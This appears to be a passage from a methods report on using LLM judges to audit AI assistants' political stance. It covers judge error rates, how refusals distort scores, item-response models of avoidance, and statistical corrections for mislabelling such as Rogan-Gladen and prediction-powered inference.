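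In practice, a judge's error rates can differ greatly between models, even on the same subject. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an example involving correctness rather than stance, in which judges marked two models' answers to exam questions. It measures a judge's quality as J, the share of correct answers the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus one. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. On biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 with Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and only 0.09 with Gemma 3 12B's. On mathematics, the figures were 0.52 and 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance.

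### Refusals

Scoring refusals at the midpoint cut DeepSeek's measured accommodation on abortion from 1.53 points to 0.36 in Timoneda's audit. DeepSeek took a position in only 24% of its answers, and 24% of 1.53 is 0.37, which explains the drop. The lower score combines how far DeepSeek moves towards the user with how often it answers, so an assistant that always answered but moved only slightly could get the same score.

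Leaving refusals out is better for measuring stance, but only if the report also shows which users got an answer. Claude took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with other users, so an average over the remaining answers mostly describes how Claude talks to strong conservatives. Timoneda therefore treats refusal as a result in its own right and reports it separately for each kind of user.

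Refusals also affect consistency scores. An assistant that refuses every paraphrase never switches sides, so it looks perfectly consistent. Ceron and colleagues discard unclear answers before testing whether a model leans one way. A model that gave 25 unclear answers and five favourable ones could therefore count as reliably in favour. This was probably rare, because they chose prompts that produced few unclear answers, but it could easily happen when today's assistants are asked open questions.

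Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, use a statistical model to separate answering from leaning. It comes from item response theory, the branch of educational testing that estimates a student's ability and the difficulty of each question together. The first stage estimates how likely a model is to avoid a given statement:

chance of avoiding = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

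Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid, b is the value of θ at which a model avoids this statement half the time, and a is how sharply the statement separates avoiders from the rest. If a = 2, a model whose θ is one unit above b avoids the statement 88% of the time. The second stage uses only the remaining answers. It places each model on a left-right scale based on how strongly the model agrees or disagrees with the statements, and gives more weight to statements that separate left from right well.

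Wachter and colleagues tried this with 105 statements on two ordinary models and on versions of them trained to be liberal or conservative. ChatGPT 3.5 avoided taking sides 92.55% of the time and a small Llama model 55.02%, while the politically trained versions did so between 0.42% and 12.56% of the time. They conclude that ordinary models tend to avoid ideology.

Separating avoidance from position is useful, but the conclusion depends on Mistral Small's labels for which answers counted as avoidance, which the item-response model treats as correct. If Mistral Small labelled "I have no opinion, but most economists support this" as avoidance, the estimate of avoidance would be too high. The second stage also has no data on what the missing answers would have been. If a model avoids statements mainly when its answer would sound right-wing, the answers it does give will lean left.

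### Wrong conclusions from model-made labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including stance and ideology, and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each one with human labels and with every set of model labels, and took the human result as correct.

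GPT-4o did best. Its labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Weighting the two kinds of case equally gives an overall risk of a wrong conclusion of 31%, compared with 50% for the smallest models.

The 26% is the most worrying figure for political audits. Random labels produced false differences only 8% of the time, so GPT-4o's errors must often have been correlated with the groups being compared, as the judge's errors were with assistants A and B. Some of the 26% is less serious. For example, a p-value of 0.06 from human labels and 0.04 from model labels counts as an error, although the evidence is nearly the same. Error rates peaked near the 0.05 threshold but remained high far from it. Newer models probably do better than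 GPT-4o, but it is unknown by how much.

Models with high accuracy could still lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, a model with an F1 score of 0.96 led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. On another, a model with an F1 score of 0.93 had a 50% risk of doing so. The risk was not significantly lower on tasks where people agreed closely with each other.

Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion that results from how a researcher sets up the labelling model, whether by accident or on purpose. It is easy to do on purpose, because for 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. Someone who evaluates AI models has the same freedom when choosing a judge. Fixing the judge and prompt in advance, or reporting the result under every judge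 tried, removes most of that freedom.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If an evaluator knows how often a judge errs in each direction, the true share of favourable answers can be worked out from the reported one. Epidemiologists have used the method since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen proposed it for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It needs two rates. Sensitivity is the share of favourable answers that the judge labels "for", and specificity is the share of the others that it correctly doesn't. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the way the errors arise:

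reported share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge labels 2,000 of assistant B's answers and marks 750 of them (37.5%) as "for". Coders then label a random 200 of those answers without seeing the judge's labels. They mark 60 as "for" and 140 as not "for". The judge was right on 54 of the 60 (90%) and 119 of the 140 (85%).

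(0.375 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.225 ÷ 0.75 = 0.30

The correction recovers the true share. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the two error rates, and here it runs from about 23% to 37%. The usual interval around the uncorrected figure is much narrower, from 35% to 40%, but doesn't contain the true share. Having the judge label 20,000 more answers would barely narrow the corrected interval, since most of the uncertainty comes from the small human-labelled sample.

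The correction assumes that the judge's error rates depend only on an answer's true label. Lee and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the correction works even if the human-coded sample has a different mix of labels from the full set. But if the judge's error rates also differ between assistants, using the same rates for all of them can make the comparison worse. Pooling the answers from A and B gives a specificity of 90% for both, and the corrected shares become 25.6% for A and 34.4% for B, which widens the false gap from 7 points to almost 9.

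The error grows because the correction formula divides by J, which magnifies any mismatch. In Fiedler's biology test, where J was very low for one model, a shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, before trusting a corrected comparison. That requires human labels for every model, which removes much of the saving in human labelling.

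The method also treats the human labels as the truth, so if the coders lean to one side, the corrected score will too. With three labels ("for", "against" and "neither"), the two rates become a three-by-three table showing how often each true label is reported as each of the three. Every row of the table needs enough human-coded answers.

### Combining human and machine labels

In the example, the 200 human labels alone would have put B's share at 30%, with an interval of about 24% to 37%. The correction was therefore no more precise than ignoring the judge. Prediction-powered inference makes better use of both kinds of label. It starts from the human result and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

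estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (judge's share in all answers − judge's share in the sample)

Suppose another random sample of 200 answers contains slightly too few favourable ones, and coders label 28% of it "for". The judge labels 35% of the sample "for" but 37.5% of all 2,000 answers, which suggests that the sample is a little low. The estimate adds this 2.5-point gap to the coders' figure after multiplying it by a weight, λ, which reflects how well the judge tracks the coders. With a λ of 0.6, the estimate is 28 + 0.6 × 2.5, or 29.5%. If the judge's labels are unrelated to the coders', λ is about zero and the estimate stays at about 28%.

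For assistant B, this shrinks the interval to about 25% to 35%, as if coders had labelled roughly 370 answers instead of 200. The judge's error rates can differ between assistants, but coders must label a separate random sample of each assistant's answers. In Fiedler's simulations, a version of this method produced intervals that contained the true gap about as often as they should, even where the shared correction failed.

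The same approach works for flip rates if coders label a random sample of pairs. The human share is then the share of those pairs that flip according to the coders, and the judge's shares are the flip rates calculated from its labels. Mistakes that the judge repeats within a pair no longer need separate treatment, because the comparison with the coders already includes them.

Baumann and colleagues tested two related correction methods. Replacing some machine labels with human ones left the rate of false differences at 30% to 38%. The better of the two corrections brought it down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but the corrected analyses missed many more real differences, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20% on average. Machine labels help more when they match the human coders' labels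 more closely, and on many of these tasks the match evidently wasn't close enough to improve on human labels alone.

### A test for replacing a coder

The alternative annotator test checks whether a model can stand in for a human coder, using the same kind of leave-one-out comparison as *Conduct Under Pressure*. It is stricter than a raw agreement figure because it accounts for how much people disagree with each other. But it assumes that the remaining coders are a suitable standard, and it counts mistakes regardless of their direction.

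Suppose each coder differs from the others on 20% of answers, equally often towards "for" and "against". The judge differs from them on only 15%, but always by labelling "neither" answers as "for". The judge agrees with the coders more than they agree with each other, so it should pass the test, given enough answers. But its labels raise the assistant's measured average lean by 0.15, while the coders' differences cancel out. Baumann and colleagues likewise found that passing the test didn't guarantee sound conclusions.
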